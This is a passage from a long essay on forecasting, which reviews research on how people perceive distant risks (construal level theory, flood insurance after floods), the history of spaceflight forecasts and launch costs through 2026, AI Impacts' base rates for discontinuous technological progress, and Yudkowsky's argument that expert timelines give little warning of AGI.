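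She also suggests that people have a limited capacity for worry. In one study, Argentine farmers worked through a planning exercise twice and rated their worries from 0 to 10. The second time, they received a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. Their worry about the climate rose and their worry about politics fell, though nothing political had changed. The farmers may only have been rating their concerns relative to each other. But if worry is limited, a person could accept that a technology will transform their trade and feel little about it because they are already worried about paying the rent.

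Weber also proposes that people stop feeling alarmed once they have taken one precaution. Farmers who were concerned about warming usually changed one thing, such as their irrigation or how they priced their crops, and then stopped. She also cites evidence that farmers who could store grain were less likely to have signed up for crop insurance. A more ordinary explanation is that a farmer with a full grain store needs insurance less.

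### Distance in time

A change that is decades away might fail to feel real because people picture it only in outline. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, people think more abstractly about events that are far off in time or space, happen to someone unlike them, or are unlikely to happen. A year before a friend's wedding, a guest thinks about love and smart clothes, but the day before, about which shoes to wear and how to get there from the hotel. Weber used the theory to argue that a coastal flood thirty years away is an abstract idea with few emotions attached, whereas a hurricane arriving tomorrow is concrete and frightening.

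In an influential 1998 study, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine everyday actions and pick one of two descriptions for each. "Locking a door", for instance, could be "putting a key in the lock" or, more abstractly, "securing the house". People who imagined doing these things next year chose more of the abstract descriptions than people who imagined doing them tomorrow. The two groups differed by 0.92 standard deviations, which is a large effect in psychology. A random person from the next-year group would give more abstract answers than a random person from the tomorrow group roughly 74% of the time.

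Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the test in 78 laboratories, following the original materials as closely as they could. Across this and three companion experiments, they collected usable answers from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The effect of time fell to 0.08 standard deviations, which lowers the 74% to about 52%, barely above chance. The effect of imagining life in a distant city instead of a nearby one fell from 0.55 in the original study to 0.04.

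The remaining two experiments had no original study to replicate. One asked people to imagine helping a friend move house if the friend got a new job, and said the chance of getting the job was either 95% or 5%. This is the closest of the four to forecasting, since it tests whether people think more abstractly about improbable events. The effect was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. The last experiment compared people similar to the participant with people unlike them and found an effect opposite to the one predicted. That effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for how positive the abstract and concrete descriptions sounded.

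Chance is a poor explanation for these results, because each experiment was almost certain to detect an effect a quarter the size of the 1998 one. Defenders of the theory object that many participants were not paying attention. Inattention would weaken any effect, but it could shrink 0.92 to 0.08 by itself only if about nine in ten participants ignored the instructions. A review of the earlier literature found a medium-sized effect, but when other researchers reanalysed the same data to correct for publication bias, they estimated an effect near zero. In the final version of their paper, published in April 2026, Calderon and colleagues called the findings "a critical challenge" for the theory.

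They used a single questionnaire and tested only whether distance makes people think abstractly. Distant events could still move people less for some other reason. Many people, for example, care a great deal whether they receive a benefit now or in a year, but much less whether they receive it in five years or six. Economists can fit a curve to this pattern, but Weber remarks that the curve mostly restates the behaviour without explaining it. A forecast for 2050 may well frighten people less than one for next month, but there is now little reason to think this is because people think about 2050 more abstractly.

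### Experience that fades

If experience makes a risk feel real, the feeling should be strongest just after a disaster. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) tests this using sales of flood insurance in the United States. These sales suit the question because homeowners decide each year whether to buy a policy, and the federal government sets the price, which barely changes after a flood. Public maps also show which properties lie in a flood plain, and most communities have decades of flood records, so one more flood adds little to what a homeowner could already have known.

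Gallagher matched national flood insurance records to large floods between 1990 and 2007. In the year of a flood, the number of policies per person in the affected community rose by 8%. The increase peaked at 9% the year after, then shrank, and after nine years he could no longer detect it. Communities that flooded again showed the same rise and decline. These percentages are relative to the existing number of policies, so a town with 100 policies gained about nine at the peak, and most of its uninsured households still did not buy insurance.

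Towns that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded town increased their purchases of flood insurance by about a third as much as the flooded town did. Their response was just as strong when the flooded town's history was unlike their own. This makes sense if people buy policies because they see pictures of flood damage, but it is an odd response to evidence about their own river.

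*What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?*, a 2014 analysis of 153 counties in Georgia, found a similar rise that quickly faded. It used data from the same federal programme, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

Flood insurance sales may decline partly because people move, not only because they forget. If insured residents leave and newcomers know nothing about the last flood, sales will fall even if nobody's memory has faded. Sales did fall back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers matter. But if newcomers have no earlier flood to remember, counties with many of them should have reacted more strongly to a new flood, and they did not. Gallagher's records count policies per community rather than following households, so they can't distinguish forgetting from moving.

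The records also can't show what homeowners believed. A model in which homeowners use the whole fifty-year flood history does not fit the sales, because one more flood would change their estimates too little to explain them. A model that gives old floods less weight fits better. Gallagher contrasts this with earlier research on a cluster of cancer cases, where ordinary Bayesian learning could explain how people revised their view of the risk. All of those cases had occurred within three years, so people had no older cases to discount.

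An older survey by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues is more relevant to the difference between explicit belief and gut expectation. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people who had been through a flood or earthquake, or knew someone who had, were more likely to buy insurance, even after the researchers controlled for how likely respondents thought another one was. Experience seems to have influenced them in some way besides raising their stated forecast. It may have taught them how much damage a flood does, but Gallagher found that floods with low damage costs raised sales as much as those with high costs, which counts against that explanation.

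### When there is nothing to remember

Floods and rare prizes have happened to somebody, but a transformative technology may have no precedent. In the button experiments, a patient student would eventually have found the 32 points. The experiments that Wulff and colleagues pooled all kept the odds fixed from one draw to the next. But if the odds are going to change, nobody can discover the new ones by drawing more often beforehand. A longer life would then add confidence without adding relevant evidence, so the oldest and most experienced people in a trade might be the most startled. This is a guess based on the logic of sampling, and these experiments could not have tested it.

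People have no memories of an unprecedented event that could fade, but those born after a major change are roughly like newcomers to a flood plain. Nobody now alive saw the first railways change how people lived, and those who read about it know it much as a new resident knows about flooding from a map. Gallagher followed floods for years rather than centuries, so the parallel is only suggestive.

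The risk-as-feelings hypothesis extends most easily to something new, because feelings can attach to mental images that people get second-hand. In one experiment, people offered to pay more for flight insurance covering death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance covering death from "all possible causes", which includes terrorism. Presumably few of them had experienced a terrorist attack. In surveys that Weber describes, people placed nuclear fallout and reactor accidents among the most dreaded hazards, though hardly any of them can have lived through either. A lack of direct experience therefore can't be enough on its own to stop a possibility from feeling real.

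Having a picture of the change, even a bad one, may matter more. That would fit Carlsmith's experience of finding the danger from AI abstract while he had no image of it. If so, then of two technological changes that people consider equally likely, the one they have seen in films should worry them more, even if the films are inaccurate. Making the other change more probable should do little to close the gap.

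## What has space exploration taught people to expect?

Films and novels have shown people life in space more often than almost any other imagined future, yet many adults long ago stopped expecting to see it. The history of spaceflight gave them reason to. Someone who was twelve when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 was still under twenty-five when Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon. Someone born the year after the last Moon landing could turn fifty without having seen anyone travel more than a few hundred kilometres from the Earth's surface. If both based their expectations on what they had watched, the first would expect much faster progress than the second.

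### Extrapolating from Apollo

Richard Nixon became president six months before the first Moon landing and soon asked a committee under his vice president what should follow it. The committee, called the Space Task Group, concluded in *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969) that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years. NASA was then spending about $4 billion a year. If spending rose to $8–10 billion a year by 1980, the group thought, a crew could leave for Mars in the mid-1980s, and the country would also have a fifty-person base in Earth orbit, a station circling the Moon and a base on its surface. A cheaper plan put the departure in 1986. NASA had outlined a mission for 1981. Its head, Thomas Paine, told the vice president that the only question was when, and that "It could be the early 1980s," as quoted in *Humans to Mars*.

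The group's confidence came from the previous twelve years, in which "what seemed impossible yesterday has become today's accomplishment". Rockets had grown just as fast. In 1965 the designer Wernher von Braun had written that a single Saturn V, the rocket that later took crews to the Moon, would carry twice as much as NASA had launched until then. The Mars date was a claim about what NASA could do if somebody paid for it. Nobody did, so the engineering half of the claim went untested, and it would be unfair to call the date a plain failure.

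The members also knew that funding was uncertain. NASA's budget had already fallen from a peak of almost $6 billion, and its workforce, including contractors, had shrunk from 420,000 to about 190,000. Public frustration at Soviet successes had helped win support for the Moon landing in 1961, but the group observed that this frustration had since gone. *The Space Shuttle Decision* describes how, on the eve of the Apollo 11 launch, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led demonstrators to Cape Canaveral, where Paine went out to meet them. By 1969 there was good evidence that the cause of Apollo's speed was disappearing, but people who remembered only the speed still expected a mission to Mars.

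When the last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972, Nixon said that people might not walk there again that century. John Logsdon (2018), in *Lessons from the Past*, argues that Nixon had ensured this outcome through his own decisions over the previous three years. When the person who sets a program's budget forecasts its future, the forecast is partly a statement of what that person has already decided.

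### What the Shuttle was supposed to cost

One piece of the 1969 plan survived, a reusable shuttle that would fly to low Earth orbit and back "in an airline-type mode". The task group gave no flight rate or price, but NASA soon gave both. According to the presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger disaster, one early plan called for a mission a week, and as late as 1985 NASA projected 24 a year by 1990. The fleet never flew more than nine missions in a year. It flew 135 between 1981 and 2011, or about four and a half a year.

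The cost estimates were also far too low. In 1972 NASA estimated that a Shuttle flight would cost about $10.5 million, or around $65 million in 2018 money. In *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, the NASA engineer Harry Jones (2018) puts the actual figure at about $1.7 billion, some 26 times as much. That comparison is a little harsh, because his figure divides the programme's entire lifetime cost by its number of flights, while the 1972 estimate covered only operations. But NASA's own costing for Congress in 2011 assumed $3 billion a year for four flights, or $750 million each, which is still more than ten times the inflation-adjusted estimate.

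The forecasters' central mistake was overestimating how often the shuttle would fly, and this explains much of their error about the price. Launch operations alone needed about 10,000 contractors and 1,000 civil servants, whom NASA had to pay whether or not anything flew. If the entire $3 billion had been a fixed cost, spreading it over 52 flights a year instead of four would have brought it down to about $58 million a flight, almost exactly what NASA had promised after allowing for inflation. That assumption is generous, because the orbiters needed expensive refurbishment after every landing, so each extra flight would have added costs of its own.

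### Forty years without a cheaper rocket

Jones also compiled the cost per kilogram, in 2018 dollars, of launching to low Earth orbit on dozens of rockets. A few of these rockets show the pattern.

| Rocket | First flew in the | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 1950s | $894,700 |
| Saturn V | 1960s | $5,200 |
| Space Shuttle | 1980s | $61,700 |
| Ariane 5G | 1990s | $13,100 |
| Falcon 9 | 2010s | $2,700 |
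| Falcon Heavy | 2010s | $1,400 |

The average launch price for rockets introduced between 1970 and 2000 was $18,500 per kilogram, with no clear trend. Only three Soviet designs, whose prices may have included subsidies, undercut the Saturn V before SpaceX's Falcon rockets did. As of 2009, therefore, no Western rocket had reached orbit for less per kilogram than the Saturn V, which NASA had retired in the 1970s.

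Some rockets flew hundreds of times and others hardly at all, so a list of rockets doesn't show what people paid on average. *From Sputnik to Starship*, by the economists Terzi and Nicoli (2026), accounts for this with a dataset of 4,405 launches. In 2024 dollars, and excluding the cost of designing the rockets, the average fell from $87,023 per kilogram in 1960 to about $20,000 in the early 1970s. After a slight rise, it stayed around that level until the early 1990s. By 2025 it had fallen to $3,868.

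Crews also stayed within low Earth orbit for more than half a century after December 1972. A person who grew up in those years and concluded that spaceflight advances slowly was reading the evidence correctly. It is harder to say whether they had learned something about spaceflight in general or only about those years.

Terzi and Nicoli fit their averages to Wright's law, a pattern the engineer Theodore Wright noticed in aircraft manufacturing in 1936. Each time the total quantity ever produced doubles, the cost per unit falls by a roughly constant percentage. In their fit, the launch cost per unit of payload falls 21.2% each time the total payload ever sent to orbit doubles. Three doublings would therefore take a cost of $1,000 down to about $490.

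The law ties progress to cumulative launches, so time matters only because launches add up over the years. If the world launches the same tonnage every year, it needs ten years to double the total from the first ten, then another twenty to double it again. An industry that is still learning can therefore look stagnant because its output isn't growing. This explains some of the flat decades but not all, since costs edged up after Apollo rather than falling slowly. The Saturn V was no longer flying, and before 1995 the cost of a given family of rockets tended to rise as it flew more.

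The percentage has not been constant either. Terzi and Nicoli estimate it at 17% per doubling during the Cold War and 44% since then, so a forecaster who fitted the law perfectly in 1985 would still have been wrong about the next forty years.

### The rockets that came back

Before 2015 the established launch companies had one large example of a reusable spacecraft to learn from, the Shuttle. In 2013 Richard Bowles of the European company Arianespace told a satellite conference in Singapore that reusability was "a dream". In April 2015 United Launch Alliance, which launched most American military satellites, announced that it would reuse only the engines of its next rocket. The engines would drop away and descend under a parachute, and a helicopter would catch them.

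The companies had a respectable argument. A booster that lands itself must carry fuel for the landing, which reduces its payload, and it costs more to develop. It saves money only if it flies often. Jones puts the world's commercial market at 25 to 35 launches a year before Falcon 9 expanded it. If every booster had flown ten times, about three new ones a year would have served that whole market, and a factory's fixed costs would have been spread over only those three. So the companies were forecasting demand as well as engineering.

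On 21 December 2015, a Falcon 9 booster landed upright at Cape Canaveral after sending its upper stage and eleven satellites towards orbit. The landing proved that this was possible, but it was still unclear whether SpaceX could refurbish a used booster cheaply and whether anyone needed so many launches. SpaceX first reflew a booster in 2017, and its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said refurbishing it had cost "substantially less than half" the price of a new one. Even so, Jones wrote in July 2018 that reuse had not yet reduced the cost of reaching space.

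SpaceX's prices were low before it landed a rocket, which makes it hard to credit the landings with cheap spaceflight. The company made most parts in-house, used nine identical engines on the Falcon 9's first stage and ran a small workforce. NASA's cost model predicted that developing SpaceX's rockets in the traditional way would have cost $1,383 million, compared with an estimated $443 million for SpaceX. Terzi and Nicoli found that the cost trend broke in 2010, the year Falcon 9 first flew and five years before one landed. They also find that over the past three decades, the average cost has fallen more because customers switched to cheaper rockets than because any one family of rockets got cheaper with practice.

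Reuse has had its largest effect on launch volume. Falcon 9 had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the end of 2025. It now flies more than three times a week, and a typical booster makes over 20 flights. The annual payload launched worldwide has grown by 31% a year since 2020, compared with 4% a year between 2000 and 2019.

SpaceX dealt with the worry about demand largely by becoming its own customer. About half of those launches carried satellites for Starlink, its internet service. The other half averaged a little over 30 a year since 2018, about the size of the whole commercial market before Falcon 9, although some of those launches were for governments. By that rough count, the established companies badly misjudged reuse but were closer on how many launches other customers would buy.

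Terzi and Nicoli expect the average launch cost to reach $1,600 per kilogram by 2030 and $300 by 2040. Like the Space Task Group, they extrapolate from a period of rapid progress, in their case the steeper trend since 2010, but they have a much longer record to draw on. They also tested their method by giving it only the data up to 2015, and its cost predictions for the following decade tended to be too high. They worry more that prices may not fall as much as costs, because SpaceX launches about three-quarters of the world's payload and so has little reason to pass on its savings.

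Fewer people now go to orbit each year than in the Shuttle's busiest years. The number was eight in 2020 and 28 in each of 2024 and 2025.

### A pessimist keeps score

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about several technologies, including human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He thought other people's dates were far too early. He predicted that some events would happen by a given year, and said of others only that they would not happen before a given year. His eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), gives a good idea of how forecasts perform when they assume that technology will arrive more slowly than people expect.

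| Event | Date Brooks gave in 2018 | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People reach orbit on a US rocket again | 2019 to 2021 | SpaceX did it in 2020 |
| A second US company does the same | By 2022 | Boeing did it in June 2024 |
| Weekly suborbital tourist flights | 2022 to 2026 | Blue Origin flew seven times in 2025 |
| Two tourists loop round the Moon | Not before 2020 | The customer pulled out in 2024 |
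| Cargo lands on Mars | Not before 2026 | Nobody has sent any |
| People on Mars use that cargo | Not before 2032 | Open |
| Permanent colony on Mars | Not before 2036 | Open |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well but were, overall, a little too optimistic. They were too optimistic even though SpaceX had been promising faster progress, with lunar tourists in 2018 and Mars cargo in 2022. He now doubts that anyone will land on Mars before 2040 or settle there before 2050.

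Brooks's correct predictions deserve less credit than they seem to. "Not before 2026" is right if cargo lands in 2027, in 2127 or never, so a forecaster who knew nothing about rockets could have scored well with such predictions. Predicting that something will happen by a deadline is riskier, and Brooks was wrong about Boeing's capsule, which came home without its crew, and about weekly tourism. In January 2026 he still expected more suborbital flights that year and thought weekly ones plausible by 2028. Within weeks Blue Origin suspended its suborbital flights to concentrate on the Moon, as Wicho (2026) recounts in *SpaceX aparca lo de ir a Marte para centrarse en la Luna*. In every dated error on the list, Brooks expected something too early, which is the mistake he had warned everyone else about.

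His largest surprise was the number of Falcon 9 launches. He had made no prediction about Falcon 9, and he writes that he "certainly did not foresee this volume of launches". A scorecard covers only the questions its author thought to ask, so his leaves this error out. If he had predicted the number of Falcon 9 launches by 2026, his figure would almost certainly have been far too low, and his errors would look less uniformly optimistic.

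Brooks explains errors of this kind by arguing that new ideas, publicity, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people go wrong when they assume one will move as fast as another. His pessimism has been most accurate about things nobody had yet made work, such as a Mars lander. By 2018, however, Falcon 9 had already flown successfully dozens of times, and SpaceX needed to launch it more often. This pattern rests on one clear example, so it is only a hypothesis, but it suggests that forecasters who expect slow progress should first check whether the technology already works.

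### Spaceflight at the end of 2026

SpaceX designed its much larger Starship so that both stages would land and fly again within hours. In May 2026, *How should we think about Starship?* (Cegłowski, 2026) described two camps who had watched the same test flights. Enthusiasts thought SpaceX had proved the concept and only needed to refine it. Sceptics answered that Starship had never reached orbit and that no upper stage had come back fit to fly again.

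Both objections weakened within six months. On 28 September the rocket's fourteenth flight narrowly reached orbit. Foust (2026), in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*, reports that one of the ship's six engines shut down on the way up and SpaceX's commentator told viewers that the flight would stop short of orbit. About ten minutes later controllers decided that the remaining engines were good enough, and the ship went on to release 26 satellites. Earlier that month Elon Musk, who runs the company, had put the chance of catching the ship on the fifteenth flight at 50–60%. The launch tower caught it on 14 November after almost a day in orbit, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). The booster, which SpaceX had first caught in October 2024, came down in the sea.

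In early August Musk planned that catch for the end of the month, and it happened about eleven weeks late. SpaceX's Mars dates have slipped by years. Short-term forecasts about the next flight of existing hardware seem to deserve more trust than long-term ones about missions that depend on a series of steps nobody has yet taken. Starship still has to refly an upper stage, which Musk expects around the turn of the year, and refuel in orbit.

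In January, Brooks was sure that Starship would not land astronauts on the Moon in 2027, and he doubted that the plan would ever work, because it depends on refuelling in space. A Starship bound for the Moon uses up most of its propellant reaching Earth orbit. Refilling it would take somewhere between 14 and more than 20 flights by other Starships, and no two ships have ever transferred super-cold propellant of this kind. NASA has since given up the 2027 date. In October it turned Artemis III, the planned landing, into a 2027 test in Earth orbit, and aimed to land with Artemis IV in 2028, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *NASA Reveals New Timeline For Artemis Moon Base Missions* (2026). CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA will test SpaceX's and Blue Origin's landers before choosing one. In 2019 the target was 2024,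 so over seven years the planned landing has gone from five years away to two.

Plans to reach Mars have slipped further. Musk presented his in 2016. A decade later, Andrew Jones reports in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026) that Starship must still demonstrate major capabilities before it could fly such a mission. In February 2026 Musk put Mars aside to concentrate on the Moon. Defector's *Let's Remember Some Publications That Said We Would Get To Mars* (2026) looks back at outlets that had repeated earlier promises of an arrival by 2026.

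People who expect fast progress in space and people who expect slow progress can both find support in these events. Launches are cheap and frequent, and a ship the size of a tower block has returned from orbit and been caught by the arms of a crane, but nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

### Why it was slow, and whether other technologies will be

If asked why she ignores her own forecast about electric cars, the petrol-station owner might say that experts once promised holidays on the Moon too. How good that reply is depends on whether what held spaceflight back could also hold back electric cars.

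Gravity is the most obvious possible reason that reaching space is so difficult. A rocket needs a change of speed of about 9.4 kilometres per second to reach low Earth orbit, including losses during the ascent. The ratio of its mass on the pad to its mass when the fuel runs out must equal *e* raised to the power of this change of speed divided by the exhaust speed. With a typical exhaust speed of 3.5 kilometres per second, the ratio is about 15, so a single-stage rocket would have to be 93% propellant. Engineers reduce the problem by dropping stages during the ascent, but rockets still have little mass to spare.

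Earth's gravity explains why rockets are difficult, but it does little to explain why they stopped getting cheaper. The Saturn V and the Shuttle faced the same gravity, yet the Shuttle cost twelve times as much per kilogram launched. The Falcon 9 burns much the same fuel as the Saturn V's first stage and costs about half as much per kilogram as the Saturn V did. Propellant is a tiny part of the price of a launch, so costs were far above the physical minimum during the decades when they stayed flat. A long stall is therefore poor evidence that a technology has reached a physical limit, although such limits can stop progress.

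Changes in funding fit the dates better. Apollo's only customer was the US government, which paid for the program to beat the Soviet Union and spent less once it had won. Any technology with a single political buyer runs the same risk. Electric cars have millions of buyers, so a president can't cancel them like a government program, although governments can withdraw subsidies.

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Promising The Moon* (2014) that demand was the deeper problem. People have not colonised space for the same reason they have not colonised Antarctica, which is cold and deadly but far more convenient. Technologies advance through steps that somebody will pay for, and there was no profitable step between a Moon landing and a Moon colony. In 2019 Alexander withdrew the post's broader claim that technological progress in general had not slowed since 1970, but his argument about the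 Moon doesn't depend on it. The number of satellites has grown while the number of astronauts has stayed flat, as his argument should have led him to expect. Cegłowski makes a similar complaint about the wider orbital economy, which its promoters have been predicting for decades. The argument doesn't apply to the station owner, because her customers already buy cars.

Rocket programs also differ in how many attempts they make. The Space Launch System, NASA's new Moon rocket, worked on its first flight in November 2022 and had not flown again when Brooks wrote three years later. SpaceX prefers to fly early, even if things break. Its first full Starship launch, in 2023, blew a hole more than twenty feet deep in the ground beneath the pad, which had neither a trench to divert the exhaust nor water to absorb its heat. Matt Bell, who was there, guesses in *Reflections from seeing the Starship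 launch firsthand* that someone had decided an early test was worth more than an intact pad.

A rocket can be made to work without frequent testing. All 13 Saturn Vs put payloads into orbit, whereas Starship took 14 flights to do so once. But Apollo needed hundreds of thousands of workers to achieve that reliability, and a rocket built that way can't be cheap. Frequent testing is even harder for Mars landings, because the planets line up for the journey only about every 26 months. Engineers who learn from each landing before attempting the next would need almost twenty years for ten attempts. Carmakers, by contrast, build millions of electric cars a year and can change the design whenever they like.

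These causes also reinforced one another. Expensive launches kept customers away, so rockets flew rarely, which kept launches expensive. SpaceX escaped this cycle by cutting its price before it was launching often, then creating much of the demand itself. Someone who had watched the cycle for forty years had little chance of predicting that one company would break it.

The owner's reply is therefore weak. Spaceflight stalled because it had one main buyer, few profitable uses and few attempts a year, and none of that is true of cars. The same reply would be stronger against a forecast of cheap electricity from laser fusion, where the leading facility is also government-owned, makes few attempts a year and has nothing to sell during development. Fusion's advocates could fairly answer that the electricity, unlike a Moon colony, would have ready customers.

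## How often does a technology break from its trend?

Spaceflight stalled for decades and then sped up, but it is only one technology. Judging a surprise in another field requires a base rate for how often progress jumps ahead of its earlier trend. One estimate comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study by the research group AI Impacts, which wanted to know whether AI might advance suddenly. By its last major update in 2020, the study covered 38 trends, including bridge length and the number of Americans dying of syphilis.

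### Measuring a jump in years

A discontinuity is a jump in performance equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* measures one in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The highest temperature at which a known material superconducted rose from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 35 kelvin in 1986, an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987, a ceramic containing yttrium, barium and copper superconducted at 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years at the earlier rate but took only one, which makes it a discontinuity of 140 years.

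The number of years depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. Another ceramic reached 105 kelvin later in 1987. At 0.41 kelvin a year, the extra 12 kelvin would equal 29 years of progress, but AI Impacts counts only 10, which implies that the assumed rate had already roughly tripled. The number of years also doesn't measure how surprised an expert should have been. The ceramic that set the 1986 record counts as only 26 years of progress, yet physicists' best theory had seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin.

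The researchers listed any jump that was at least ten years ahead of the previous trend, and called it large if it was at least a century ahead. They also labelled a jump "robust" if one of them judged that it departed from a clear trend, as AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains. When the earlier records are sparse or erratic, a new one can be a hundred years ahead of the best-fitting line without giving much reason for surprise.

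### Ten large jumps

The group found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
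| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
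| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yttrium ceramic, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump. At that rate, someone who follows one technology for fifty years has about a 5% chance of seeing one. But these jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in the average trend.

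The 0.1% figure weights every trend equally. When AI Impacts instead pooled the years from all the trends, the rate was about 0.02%, because the pool includes thousands of years of ancient building and other early history with poor records. Both figures are valid, but the higher one is more useful for someone following a modern technology.

### Which way the sample leans

The AI Impacts researchers looked specifically for jumps. They gathered about ninety suggestions from friends, social media and searches for abrupt-looking graphs, and Discover reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for good examples. A sample collected this way is likely to overstate how often technologies in general jump, so AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound.

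The study may also have missed some jumps, because several of its records cover short periods. The count grew as the work went on. An earlier AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, listed only about five verified jumps of more than ten years. Even so, 0.1% a year is probably too high for a technology picked at random, since the researchers chose their trends largely because somebody suspected a jump.

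This rate is probably also higher than the rate for the things people most want to forecast. Sixteen of the trends tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these contained 73 of the 88 jumps. Six others came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day, and these contained only two jumps. Engineers can improve one feature a lot if they neglect the others. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years.

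The estimate that the *Great Eastern* was 400 years early also assumes that ship size grows exponentially. Royal Navy ships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinity within a couple of decades. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. But nobody built a bigger ship for some forty years, so it was still an outlier.

Superconductors look more like a lasting change in trend. AI Impacts puts the rise in the record temperature for superconductivity at 5.7 kelvin a year after 1986, up from 0.41 before. The 1987 jump to 93 kelvin raises that average, but the record then rose to 203 kelvin by 2015, a pace of about 4 kelvin a year, or ten times the old rate.

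Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. A forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know how often jumps come with a change of pace, and that proportion is lower. Twenty trends contained a jump, and 14 of those 20 had one that coincided with a change of pace. Many had several jumps, so the proportion for a single jump must be lower still. The count was also quick and made by eye. Progress can also change pace without a jump, as the cost of reaching orbit did after 2010.

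### Shocks from smooth trends

People can be astonished by a technology that has kept to its trend. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program, as measured by a Swedish association, never jumped by as much as ten years of progress at the previous rate. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, during that steady rise. A machine's strength can grow gradually and still lead to a sudden event, such as the first win over a champion.

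A threshold of this kind can also produce a true jump. In 1919 two British airmen flew a converted bomber across the Atlantic at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been improving for sixteen years, but none affected the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly some 1,600 miles nonstop. The Wright brothers' first machine had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, so even if it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. A forecaster could have predicted a leap around 1919 by plotting the range of aeroplanes, but not by plotting the speed of ships.

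Whether nuclear weapons broke from the trend also depends on what is measured. Katja Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* looks at cost, and puts an early atomic bomb at $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920 (all figures in 2014 dollars). The comparison is rough and favours TNT, because it compares a complete nuclear weapon with bare explosive, but it gives no sign that the bomb made destruction suddenly cheaper.

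AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests avoiding surprises by finding and forecasting measures that don't change abruptly. This helps only to the extent that those measures capture what people care about. A general who tracked the price of explosive power in dollars per ton would have forecast it about right and still been astounded that one aircraft could destroy a city.

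### Experts close to the work

AI Impacts' method can't count the first appearance of a capability, because a jump needs an earlier trend to depart from. The table therefore omits the first powered flight and the first nuclear chain reaction. With no record to extrapolate, people relied on the judgement of those who knew the subject best. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives three examples, some stronger than others, of how wrong such judgements can be.

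In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew in December 1903. Wilbur told this story in a 1908 speech, when he was famous, so it is a recollection rather than a forecast recorded at the time. It is still the clearest of the three cases, because he was as well placed as anyone to know.

In 1933, Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". Yudkowsky says the remark was about fission, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford was talking about bombarding atoms with particles one at a time, which does use more energy than it releases. He was right about the methods he knew but wrongly assumed there would never be others.

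The third example is Enrico Fermi, who led the 1942 reactor team that Wigner belonged to. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, who was present, remembered Fermi calling a chain reaction a remote possibility, then putting the chance at 10% when a colleague pressed him. The two accounts agree on the number, and the estimate was hardly a blunder, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi later said nuclear power was fifty years away, but says he didn't keep the citation.

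### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky uses these cases to argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He thinks an expert who says that something is decades away usually means "I don't see how to do it", and that the expert feels the same way fifty years before the breakthrough as two years before. If experts are equally likely to say "decades" in both situations, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a listener's credence.

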